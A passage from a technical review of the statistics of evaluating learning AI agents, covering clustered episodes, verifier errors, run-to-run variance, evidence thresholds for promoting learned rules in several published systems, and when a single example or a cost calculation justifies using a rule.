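n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. It is 0 if episodes in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

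Suppose the expense agent succeeds on 20 reports, five from each of four conferences. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 reports are equivalent to about 6.7 independent ones, and the exact lower bound on the success rate falls from 86% to about 64%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to four, and the bound is 47%. The company needs reports from more conferences, because with ρ at 0.5, even thousands of reports from these four would be equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones.

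This effect can be large in real evaluations. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large, so the questions gave about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by just 10%. A developer therefore can't work out from group size alone how much evidence is lost, and has to estimate ρ from data.

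But estimating it from four groups is difficult. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found the usual correction for groups unreliable in small samples. They favour Bayesian models that include the groups explicitly.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts at the same task. It recommends averaging the attempts at each task before calculating the error, because pooling them would treat them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies a correction for the same reason. If the expense agent files each of four reports five times in a test copy of the accounts software, its 20 episodes cover only four reports.

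### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier that marks some failures as successes, and some successes as failures, makes two versions of an agent look more alike than they are. If p is the true success rate, the share of episodes that the verifier passes is

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the verifier passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes.

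If a verifier is wrong 15% of the time in each direction (TPR 0.85, FPR 0.15), true success rates of 60% and 80% become measured rates of 57% and 71%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the number of episodes needed with each version roughly doubles, from 82 to 184. For true rates of 60% and 65%, it also roughly doubles, from about 1,470 to about 3,100.

The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the verifier becomes less accurate. In the experiment by Allard and colleagues described earlier, an agent judged its own success correctly 70% of the time. If it misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, using its judgments to detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% would take about 600 episodes per version. A verifier that misjudges half of all successes and half of all failures provides no information, however many episodes it judges.

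Verifier errors can also keep a reliable agent from getting a clean record. If the verifier wrongly fails 15% of successes and wrongly passes 15% of failures, a perfect agent would pass only 85% of episodes and would almost never pass 59 in a row. An agent that is 90% reliable would pass 78%. A company that required a measured success rate of 90% would therefore reject every agent, given enough episodes.

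*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to correct the threshold. People label a small set of cases to estimate the verifier's TPR and FPR. The formula above then converts the threshold for the true rate into one for the rate the verifier reports. The estimates are uncertain too, especially if the labelled set is small, so a company that treats them as exact will be overconfident.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier makes the same errors with both versions of the agent. If a rule makes the agent write more confident explanations, a model acting as verifier might pass more bad reports. Running more episodes would then make the estimated pass rate more precise but would not correct this bias.

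### When identical runs disagree

Scores can vary widely between runs of the same task. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A comparison based on one run of each model could have favored either one.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found similar instability in whether agents finish a task at all. Across four tasks, 42% of the tested agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

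Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, running each agent ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but 15.5% every time.

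Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, didn't remove the variation. Small differences in how computers do the calculations can still change which piece the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference on the same tasks takes about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36.

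IBM had the same problem when it tested the rules learned by altk-evolve. Jayaram and colleagues had expected a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed to make runs comparable. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the total score barely moved between identical runs, but about 32 of the 168 test tasks changed outcome. Because of this variation, they reclassified a 1.2-point lead over ACE, measured with the model gpt-oss-120b, from a win to a tie.

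Their cutoff, which treats differences under about five tasks as noise, may still be too lenient. If 32 tasks change outcome and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 tasks. Two runs of the same setup would differ by six or more tasks over a third of the time. A difference between a single pair of runs would have to reach about 11 tasks to be significant at the usual 5% level. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks with all its rules meets that standard, but the seven-task advantage of selected rules over the full set with gpt-oss-120b would not if that model's results vary as much.

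IBM got clearer evidence by repeating runs in a later test. With GPT-4.1 running the company's CUGA assistant, rules raised the average over three runs by only about two tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues say this doesn't establish the size of the effect. They then tried GLM-5.3-Flash, which completed 87.5% and 88.1% of tasks in two runs without rules, and 92.9% and 93.5% in two runs with all of them. The gap of about nine tasks was much larger than the one-task difference between repeated runs.

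The earlier figures of 82 and 1,470 already allow for this variation, because they assume a different report for every episode and each outcome includes the agent's luck. The variation affects a paired comparison more, because pairing removes differences in difficulty between tasks but not differences between runs. In IBM's test, identical versions gave different results on 19% of tasks, almost as many as the 20% assumed in the paired example above.

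Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points for an ordinary comparison to reach the 5% standard. Pairing lowers the required difference to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

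Repeating one task, however, can't replace testing on a variety of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on a single task and estimated that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, while telling different agents apart would take 39 to 113. Those runs would show which version was better at that task, but not how either would do on others.

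Miller's formula shows how repeating tasks compares with adding new ones. In one example, each version attempts 198 tasks once, and the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect is about 13 points. Ten attempts at each task lower this to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, using those 1,980 episodes per version on 1,980 different tasks would lower it to about 4 points. If the company has plenty of expense reports, it should run each one once with each version and repeat reports only when it has no new ones left.

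## What evidence thresholds do agent systems use, and do they help?

The expense agent can need dozens or even hundreds of reports to test a single rule, but developers of learning agents usually require far fewer examples. Their systems often promote a rule after two or three supporting episodes, and only some of the developers have tried other thresholds.

The criteria in the table come from six systems. StepLearn, from *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns rules for browsing websites and doing simulated household chores. The Auto Skill Evolver, from *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), learns how to word requests to an image generator. A widely copied self-improvement skill, a file of instructions that users can install, does a similar job for the open-source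 agent OpenClaw. Consolidated Memory is one of the methods that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares on simulated trading. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools rules from several agents, and *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) corrects mistakes in the use of software tools.

| System | What promotion requires | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
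| StepLearn | Confirmation in at least 2 later episodes, and in at least 67% of those with a clear result | Chosen |
| Auto Skill Evolver | Support that reaches a set number and exceeds the contradictions | Chosen for each benchmark |
| OpenClaw skill | 3 recurrences, in at least 2 distinct tasks, within 30 days | Chosen |
| Consolidated Memory | The same proposal from 2 episodes | Tested against 1 episode |
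| MemCo | A Wilson lower bound of at least 0.35 | Tested against 0.25, 0.50 and the raw rate |
| RIMRULE | A rule that saves more than it costs to state | Tested against unmerged rules and merging by a model |

### StepLearn: use now, trust later

StepLearn lets a new rule guide the agent for the rest of the current episode, then withholds it until later episodes have confirmed it. It does this because a rule may help immediately, long before there is enough evidence to know whether it works in general. For example, if a web agent picks the wrong search result because it overlooked one of the user's requirements, a reminder to check them all may help at the next step.

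A simple program watches for events such as an error, a new page or two steps without progress. After one of these, a small language model may write a rule and a prediction that a program can check. For example, one rule for a shopping site was to click the account link to reach the customer's account page, with the prediction that the web address would change and the agent would get closer to its goal. An error would count against the rule.

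StepLearn tests the prediction in later episodes without showing the agent the rule. If the setting and the type of action the agent chooses match the rule, StepLearn freezes the prediction, carries out the action and compares the result with the prediction. Freezing the prediction prevents the system from adjusting it to fit the result.

StepLearn doesn't count the episode that suggested a rule as evidence. If the model writes the same rule again in another episode, StepLearn merges the two versions and excludes that episode too. Every other episode contributes at most one verdict, for or against, so twenty similar clicks in one episode count no more than once. In Altk-evolve, by contrast, each repetition of a rule adds to its support.

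StepLearn promotes a candidate rule if it has at least two confirmations and a precision of at least 67%, where precision is the share of verdicts that confirm the prediction. Two confirmations out of two verdicts are enough, but two out of three is 66.7%, just below the threshold. A rule with one contradiction therefore needs three confirmations, and a rule with two contradictions needs five. StepLearn rejects a candidate if it has at least two contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations.

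Despite these precautions, the verdicts lean towards confirmation. Rewards on these tasks often arrive only at the end, so many predictions stay unresolved until then. Success counts in a rule's favour, but failure counts against it only if the agent also got stuck in a loop. Other failures leave the prediction unresolved. StepLearn also excludes evidence from the episode that produced a rule, but not from other attempts at the same task. In the experiments the agent attempted every task five times, so a rule from the first attempt could get both its confirmations from the second and third.

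Even an unbiased verdict would only show whether a rule's prediction is accurate, not whether the rule is useful. Clicking an account link nearly always changes the web address, so a rule that predicts this would be accurate, but the agent might have clicked the link without it. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work whether following a rule causes better results.

Over five rounds of 155 web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5-mini succeeded 59.9% of the time with StepLearn, 55.6% with EvoTest (the best competing method) and 46.5% with no learning between episodes. On 134 household tasks, the figures were 84.0%, 71.3% and 21.6%. With a Qwen model, StepLearn beat EvoTest by 2.2 percentage points on the web tasks and 4.2 on the household tasks. These results don't isolate the effect of promoted rules, because the agent also used new rules immediately and, on the web tasks, could retrieve successful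 trajectories.

Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of what mattered. Withholding new rules during the episode that produced them lowered performance by 0.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and the tasks, and writing rules only at the end of each episode lowered it by 1.2 to 8.0. None of these experiments changed the two promotion thresholds or skipped the test before promotion, so they can't show whether two confirmations work better than one or five. Zhao and colleagues describe the criterion as heuristic.

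StepLearn uses separate thresholds to withdraw promoted rules, based on how episodes turn out when the agent retrieves those rules. It sets support at 8 and precision at 25% for web tasks, and 6 and 34% for household tasks. If a web rule stays until its precision drops below 25% over at least eight episodes, it could survive while the agent succeeds little more than half as often as it did without learning. Even so, turning off these safeguards lowered performance by 2.9 to 7.6 points. With them off, success in the GPT-5-mini run on household tasks fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth.

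### How often a coin flip would pass

Suppose a rule predicts no better than a coin flip, so half of the episodes that test it confirm it. If the episodes are independent, the rule has a 25% chance (0.5²) of passing on its first two verdicts. It can also pass with three confirmations and one contradiction, which raises its chance of passing by the fourth verdict to 37.5%. If testing continues until StepLearn either promotes or rejects the rule, the chance of promotion is about 40%.

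The test is much better at stopping predictions that are usually wrong. A prediction that comes true 20% of the time has about a 5% chance of promotion, while one that comes true 90% of the time has a 96% chance by the fourth verdict. Requiring five confirmations in a row would cut the chance to 3% for a prediction that is right half the time, but it would also cut the chance to 59% for one that is right 90% of the time.

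A prediction can also be accurate without being informative. If nine clicks in ten open a new page, the prediction that a click will open one has a 96% chance of passing, whatever advice comes with it. A stricter test would compare each prediction's accuracy with how often the predicted effect happens anyway.

### Simple counts

The OpenClaw skill adds a pattern to the agent's standing instructions after it has recurred three times within 30 days, in at least two distinct tasks. Repeated attempts at one task are therefore not enough to add a rule, as they can be in StepLearn. The time limit keeps the agent from combining a recent failure with one from last year, when the software may have been different.

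But the skill's criterion counts the times a pattern appeared without accounting for the times it could have appeared but didn't. Suppose 2% of expense reports fail by chance in a way that looks like the same mistake. An agent that files 20 reports in 30 days has less than a 1% chance of seeing three such failures, while an agent that files 200 has a 76% chance. Three recurrences can therefore be strong evidence of a real pattern when an agent files few reports, but almost no evidence when it files many.

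The Auto Skill Evolver treats a rule as mature once its support reaches a threshold, τ, and exceeds the number of contradictions. Mature rules go into the skills that help the agent write its first request to the image generator. Wang and colleagues set τ separately for each benchmark, so there is no single value that another developer could copy.

Requiring more support than contradiction is a weak test over a long record. Even if each verdict on a rule is a coin flip, support is certain to exceed contradiction at some point after reaching τ, as long as verdicts keep coming and the system doesn't archive or rewrite the rule first. The learned skills raised the average score on four image benchmarks from 79.28 to 81.83. This gain doesn't show that the threshold was a good one, because the paper's ablations vary how the image generator is trained, not τ.

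### One episode or two

Lin and colleagues directly compared thresholds of one and two. Their agent traded in a simulated market and could update its memory after each of five learning episodes. The researchers froze copies of the memory during learning and tested them on held-out episodes.

Single-Evidence Memory could use a rule after one episode. Consolidated Memory could use a rule only after two episodes had produced the same strategy for the same conditions, whether or not the second episode made money.

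The table gives each memory's result relative to an agent without memory, in points on the benchmark's trading score.

| Test | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes like the learning ones | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| Episodes with changed information or opponents | −0.166 | +0.062 |
| Improvement after the market's behaviour reversed | +0.716 | −0.180 |

Waiting for a second episode before accepting a rule avoided most of the harm on new episodes, but gave almost no benefit over having no memory. With only five learning episodes, few rules may have had time to qualify. The best method in the study, which tried changes on earlier cases before accepting them, gained 1.597 points on the first of these tests.

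The last row suggests a drawback to waiting for more evidence. The market followed one pattern for three episodes, then the opposite pattern for two. A replacement rule needed both of the last two episodes to qualify, unless the model explicitly cancelled the old rule, whereas Single-Evidence Memory could change after the first. Single-Evidence Memory also had more to recover from, because it began this part of the test 0.628 points below the agent without memory. It finished only 0.088 points above that agent.

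No method's improvement after the reversal remained statistically significant once Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. In a separate test, Consolidated Memory's gain ranged from 0.479 to 2.355 depending on the order of the same five learning episodes. That range is more than four times the gap between the two memories in the first row. A second episode plausibly protects against a misleading first one and slows corrections, but this experiment is too noisy to measure either effect.

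### MemCo's statistical bound

MemCo uses a confidence bound instead of a count. Several agents learn in their own environments, and a rule enters a shared memory when enough of their episodes support it. MemCo first replaces particular objects with roles, so a rule for cleaning a cloth at a kitchen sink and another for cleaning soap at a bathroom basin can both become a rule for cleaning an object at a water source. If the conditions, actions and outcomes then match exactly, MemCo merges the rules and adds up their supporting and contradicting episodes.

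The rule is promoted if the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on its support rate, given by the formula in the last section, is at least 0.35. For n supporting episodes and no contradictions, the formula reduces to

L = n / (n + z²)

where z is 1.645. One clean episode gives a bound of 0.27, two give 0.43 and three give 0.53, so two are enough. The more cautious exact method gives 0.22 for two episodes and 0.37 for three, and would therefore require three.

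MemCo's test requires three supporting episodes for a rule with one contradiction and five for a rule with two. StepLearn requires the same numbers, although its developers didn't use a confidence bound to set them. The two criteria differ for longer records. StepLearn never promotes a rule whose precision is below 67%, but MemCo would promote one with 14 supporting and 14 contradicting episodes, because that record is long enough to put the bound at 0.35. A statistical bound accounts for small samples, but developers still have to decide how often a rule must hold, and MemCo's 35% is a low standard.

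Liao and colleagues tested this choice on household tasks with the model Qwen3-32B. They rebuilt the shared memory from the same recorded episodes with three different bounds, which for clean records amount to thresholds of one, two and three episodes.

| Required bound | Clean episodes needed | Shared rules | Success, familiar layouts | Success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 735 | 96.4% | 97.9% |
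| 0.35 | 2 | 426 | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 294 | 96.1% | 97.5% |

Raising the threshold from one clean episode to three removed 60% of the rules and hardly changed the success rate. The largest difference, 1.3 points, is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs on familiar layouts in the main experiment. The higher thresholds shrank the memory without measurable harm, but these results are no evidence that the agent became more reliable.

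Liao and colleagues also tried promoting any rule with a raw support rate of at least 0.35, which a single supporting episode satisfies. The shared memory then held 736 rules, and the success rate was 2.3 points lower on familiar layouts and 1.4 points lower on new ones than with the Wilson bound. They take this as support for how the bound treats small samples.

The sweep casts doubt on that reading, because much of the bound's apparent advantage could be noise. Any rule that meets the 0.25 bound also has a raw rate above 0.35, unless it is based on more than 50 episodes, so the memories with 735 and 736 rules must be almost identical. Yet their success rates differed by 1.3 points on familiar layouts and 1.4 on new ones.

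The threshold may have mattered so little because MemCo filters the rules again before the agent sees them. It checks whether each rule fits the current state, progress and goal, and it supplies fewer than two memory entries at a time on average. When Liao and colleagues gave the agent a fixed set of five local and five shared entries instead, success fell by 10.7 points on familiar layouts and 16.1 on new ones. Selecting rules that fit the situation had a much larger effect than requiring one more supporting episode.

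### When a rule is worth its length

RIMRULE has no minimum number of episodes. It keeps a rule if the failures the rule corrects justify its length. A model compares a failed trajectory with a correct one and writes a rule, which must then improve the agent's result on that same task. Once it has a collection of such rules, RIMRULE tries deleting each one or making it more general, and accepts a change if it lowers

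MDL(H) = α Σ ℓ(r) − [k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

Here H is the set of rules, ℓ(r) is the length of rule r in a compact symbolic form, and α is the weight given to each unit of length. The rules correct k of n recorded failures, and p = k/n. The first term is the weighted length of the rules, and the second is the length needed to record which failures they correct. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle that a pattern is worth stating only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length.

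Suppose the rules correct 80 of 100 failures. With logarithms to base 2, losing one correction raises the second term by about 2.0 bits, losing two raises it by 3.8, and losing three raises it by 5.6. A rule that takes 5 bits to state must therefore account for at least three corrections that the other rules don't provide, while a rule half as long needs two. Longer rules need more evidence, which makes sense because they can include more incidental details of a single episode.

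When the rules correct about half of the failures, correcting one more barely lowers the formula's second term. Below half, correcting fewer failures lowers it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting no failures would minimise this term, but say this never happens in practice because RIMRULE starts with a set of rules that already performs well. The formula also considers only past failures, so it doesn't penalise a rule for spoiling tasks that the agent used to get right.

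The description-length principle determines how evidence and length trade off, but developers still have to choose α, which sets how strict the test is. With a higher α, a rule must make more corrections to pass. Gao and colleagues chose the value that gave the best accuracy on the recorded failures, and they report similar performance over a wide range of values.

They tested the method with Llama 3.2 on ToolHop, a set of questions that require several tool calls, and on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right function.

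| Rules given to the agent | ToolHop accuracy | BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| All, before merging | 27.6% | 54.8% |
| Merged by a model's judgement | 27.5% | 52.1% |
| Consolidated by description length | 31.1% | 56.6% |

Consolidation cut the number of rules from 72 to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL. On questions about tools that never appeared in training, it added only about one point on each benchmark. The ToolHop figures in the table come from 70 test questions, so the 3.5-point gain over the unmerged rules amounts to two or three questions.

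RIMRULE may outperform merging by a model as much because of its evidence as because of its formula. Calculating k requires determining which failures the agent corrects when it has the rules. StepLearn's confirmations come from episodes in which the agent couldn't see the rule, so they can show that a prediction was right but not that the rule would have changed the outcome.

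## When is one example enough?

A rule about a rare situation may never get a second example. If developers require two or three examples, their agent discards every rule that has only one, including the correct ones. A minimum of two would have removed 144 of the 191 rules that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for IBM's altk-evolve.

Jayaram and colleagues argue that these rules were worth keeping. In an early version of their merging step, they asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules. The model produced twelve, which read well and raised the share of completed test tasks by 2.9 percentage points. Using all 191 rules raised it by 9.5 points. They attribute the difference to the 144 rules with a support of 1, since models tend to drop advice that came up only once when they summarise.

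Out of 168 test tasks, the agent completed 134 without rules, 139 with the twelve, 144 with the 47 rules that had a support of at least 2, and 150 with all 191. Adding the 144 single-support rules gained six tasks, only about half of the improvement from twelve rules to 191. Each setup was run only once, and by the earlier estimate two identical runs would differ by that much over a third of the time. Jayaram and colleagues compared setups on the test tasks, but this matters less here because they had decided to try the full set before any test run.

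Their later test with GLM-5.3-Flash gives better evidence, because they ran each setup twice. Using all 164 rules together raised the share of completed tasks by about five percentage points, but using only the 29 rules with a support of at least 3 raised it by less than one. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on rules with a support of 1 or 2.

The weaker gpt-oss-120b shows no such benefit. It did best with the selection of about 29 rules described earlier, and even a fixed core of 24 well-supported rules scored slightly higher than all 199. The differences are small enough to be noise, but the remaining 170 or so rules did not visibly help. Requiring at least three examples per rule would have removed almost all of GLM-5.3-Flash's improvement but little or none of gpt-oss-120b's, which is a good reason not to set the same minimum for every agent.

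### What a single observation can settle

The earlier sample size calculations assumed that luck affects each outcome. But some environments are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If accounts software rejects every receipt in HEIC format, submitting the same file again reveals nothing new, and the agent has to find some other way to work out which feature of the report caused the rejection.

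One well-designed test can reveal a lot in such an environment. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models an invented programming language with a misleading manual and 31 hidden rules to discover. Each model could make up to 48 calls to test programs before its final attempt at 70 held-out tasks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program whose output revealed two hidden rules about how the language counts positions in a list. The program was so informative because every value it returned differed from what the manual predicted. At least one of the two rules mattered in 51 of the 70 tasks. After that round of tests, the model could state 28 of the 31 rules, and its accuracy had risen from 11.0% to 81.9%.

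Other examples don't reveal the cause, no matter how often they are repeated. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. Suppose an agent learns that a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon, and a captain who is a surgeon requires a short purple one. The agent can't tell from these examples whether class or role determines size. If a ranger who is a surgeon then requires a large purple weapon, the agent can infer that class determines size and role determines colour.

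Zheng and colleagues varied how many demonstrations they gave GPT-5.4-mini and gpt-oss-120b. On most tasks, performance rose until there were enough demonstrations to identify the rule, then levelled off when the models received twice as many. On one type of task, performance peaked earlier and then fell, apparently because the models were copying weapons from the demonstrations. Success after a few examples therefore doesn't prove that a model has found the rule.

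Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of examples needed. Anyone who sees the software reject a HEIC file will suspect the format before the length of the employee's name. But this helps only if the environment is ordinary. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could infer features of a language's grammar from examples. When the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the language, they fell back on the pattern most common among languages. An agent working with unusual accounts software could make the same mistake and write down how most accounts software behaves instead of how this software does.

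### When the error message explains the mistake

An error message can replace many examples. If the software responds "HEIC files are not supported", the agent doesn't have to compare dozens of accepted and rejected receipts. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much different kinds of feedback help when an agent must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with |S| options at each step. It measures difficulty as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which each can still reveal something new.

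The last column of the table applies their results to a form with four fields of ten options each. The formulas ignore constant factors, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Form with four fields |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is correct | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | \|S\| × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 4 |
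| The complete correct answer | 1 | 1 |

A verifier that reports only success or failure gives the feedback in the first row, so an agent learning from it needs far more attempts than one that can read an explanation. The results hold only if the feedback is right on average and the agent can interpret it. If the accounts software can't read a HEIC file and reports "date missing", the agent will learn the wrong rule from that single example.

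### Ruling out the other explanations

Without an explanation, the number of examples an agent needs depends on how many candidate rules it has to consider. Learning theory gives a bound on this number for a finite set H of candidates, one of which is exactly right. The bound holds when the feedback contains no errors and the examples are independent and come from the same mix of tasks the agent will face later.

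Consider a candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of tasks. The chance that it fits n examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are fewer than |H| such candidates, so the chance that at least one of them fits every example is below |H|e^(−εn). Keeping that chance at or below δ requires

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the agent can choose any candidate that fits them all and be at least 1 − δ confident that the candidate is right on at least 1 − ε of tasks.

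Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that a rule about rejections is right for at least 90% of reports, so δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. If the agent considers only one rule, fixed in advance, the bound is 30 examples, almost the same as the 29 successes in a row calculated earlier. With four candidate explanations, such as the file's format, its size, a missing date and a wrong category, the bound is 44. With every possible combination of 20 features, or about a million candidates, it is 169. That is less than four times as many examples as for four candidates, because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|.

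Even 44 examples is far more than one, because the bound has to cover wrong rules that are nearly right, and random examples seldom expose those. One example is enough if every wrong rule under consideration makes a false prediction about it, because that example then eliminates them all.

An agent that chooses its own tests can come closer to this ideal. With four explanations, it could submit a report that the software would accept under two of them and reject under the other two. The result rules out two explanations, and a second such test leaves one. Narrowing a million explanations to one would take about 20 tests, if the agent could always find a test that splits the remaining explanations evenly.

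Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) show in *InductionBench* how much the choice of examples matters. They give a model strings of letters before and after a hidden transformation and ask for the rules behind it. With a two-letter alphabet and changes that depend on two letters at a time, they count 16 possible transformations, and six particular strings are enough to identify the right one. The bound for random strings is 58, which guarantees only 90% accuracy with 95% confidence.

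### How well models learn from a few observations

These calculations assume a learner that considers every candidate rule and discards those that don't fit. Language models fall short of this, though they have improved. In early 2025, Hua and colleagues found that when models were given more distinct examples than they needed, their rules fit the examples less often. Repeating the same examples did much less harm, so the length of the prompt wasn't the main problem. When models missed a rule, they usually failed to detect any pattern. The next most common error was proposing a rule that was too general.

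Models also stopped looking too soon. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) asked five models to work out what an imaginary alien market refuses to sell, which is anything with a "p" or "m" in its name. When the models could decide how many words to try, GPT-5 did best, largely because it tried many more. The researchers then required a fixed number of trials, from 5 to 90, with three runs for each number, and results improved markedly.

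A common first guess was "apple". The market refused it, and some models concluded that the aliens reject words with a double "p". The market also refused other words with a double "p", which appeared to confirm this. Trying "pear" would have shown that a single "p" is enough for a refusal.

How often informative cases come up also matters. About 32% of common English words contain a "p" or an "m", so an agent that tries words at random has a 95% chance of at least one refusal within 8 words. If the market refused only words with a "z", which make up 1.3% of the list, the agent would need to try 231 words for the same chance. Both rules are deterministic and equally simple, and one refusal is informative under either, so the difference comes from how rare the refused words are.

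Extra tests didn't help in a newer benchmark, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models choose actions in simulated settings such as finance and cybersecurity. A hidden rule, which changed partway through, determined the best action. On a scale where random choices average 0% and perfect choices score 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%. Requiring the models to run more tests raised the average number of distinct tests from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. When the models could instead keep the earlier cases they had been scored on, the average score rose by 9.4 points.

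Wang and colleagues conclude that the models probably chose uninformative tests, although they didn't measure this directly. The rules the models inferred were more often incomplete than wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95% of the factors it named did affect the outcome, but it found only 67% of the factors that mattered. A rule drawn from a few observations may therefore correctly include one condition but miss another.

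*ExplorationBench* also found that the choice of tests matters. When the ten systems designed their own tests, half scored above 67% in the invented programming language, counting the best of three runs. When every system was given the same fixed series of tests, the median was 5.7%. Results were erratic, though, and three runs of Kimi K3 with the same budget ended with scores between 5.7% and 79.0%. Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time.

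Models can learn from a handful of complete episodes. *Learn2Play Bench* gives agents five or ten attempts at each of 20 games with hidden, deterministic rules. Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, improved by 27 points on a normalised scale between its early and late attempts. Its peak score averaged 81.8, close to the 84.3 for the best of 21 to 30 human players in each game. The stronger models tested hypotheses about a game and revised them when the results contradicted them. Weaker models sometimes changed several things at once and couldn't identify which change had mattered, and one agent adopted an overly broad ban after a single failed attempt.

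All of these environments give accurate feedback, which real verifiers often don't. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer rules from ten examples, some of them wrong. One task was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. DeepSeek-V3 solved 50.0% of these problems when all ten examples were correct and 24.3% when one was wrong, but GPT-4o improved from 68.3% to 75.3%. Errors made results less stable, and in some cases about 30% of individual problems changed outcome even though overall accuracy stayed the same.

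Newer models may do better, but no model can determine from a single example whether the feedback was wrong. If a verifier misjudges 15% of episodes, about one in seven rules learned from a single episode is based on wrong feedback. The bound on how many examples are needed also fails, because the correct rule may not fit examples with wrong feedback.

### What a mistake would cost

An agent doesn't have to be sure of a rule to benefit from following it. Let p be the probability that the rule gives the right action in the next case, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost if it doesn't. Following the rule is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or

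p > C / (B + C)

The evidence determines p, while the costs determine how high p has to be.

Suppose the expense agent has seen one HEIC receipt rejected and then accepted after conversion to PDF, and it writes the rule "convert HEIC receipts before submitting them". If the rule is right, following it saves $5 of staff time on the next such receipt. If the rule is wrong, the unnecessary conversion costs $0.05. The agent should follow the rule if p, the probability that the rule is right, is above 1%.

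After another episode, the agent writes "if a submission times out, submit the report again". Resubmitting also saves $5 if the first submission failed. But if the first one went through, the company pays the claim twice and spends $200 recovering the money. The agent should follow this rule only if p is above 97.6%. Jayaram and colleagues discuss the double submission by IBM's expense assistant and warn that repeated calls in finance or insurance can create duplicate claims or payments.

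With a uniform prior, a rule that has worked n times without failing has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of working next time. One success gives 67%. That is ample for converting the receipt, but the agent would need 39 successes in a row to break even on submitting a report again. A company with a more sceptical prior would require more successes.

Making the action safer may be cheaper than collecting that many examples. Suppose the agent can pay 50 cents to check whether the first submission arrived. If it always checks before submitting again, the rule is worthwhile when p is above 10%, so one example is enough. The agent should keep checking as long as more than one repeat submission in 400 would create a duplicate. Under the same uniform prior, it would need about 398 successes in a row before it could stop checking.

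The calculation covers a single use, but a promoted rule can repeat its mistake until somebody notices. People notice a rejected report at once, but they may miss unnecessary conversions for a year, and at five cents each, 10,000 of them cost $500. It can therefore make sense to use a new rule immediately without yet trusting it permanently, as StepLearn does.

IBM's results come from AppWorld, where payments and emails are simulated, so a bad rule can make the agent fail a test task but can't send anyone's money to the wrong account. There, it makes sense to give a strong model 144 rules with one example each. An agent that handles real payments could still use most of them, but any rule that tells it to do something it can't undo should require more evidence or a check.

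## How does testing many candidate rules change the number needed?

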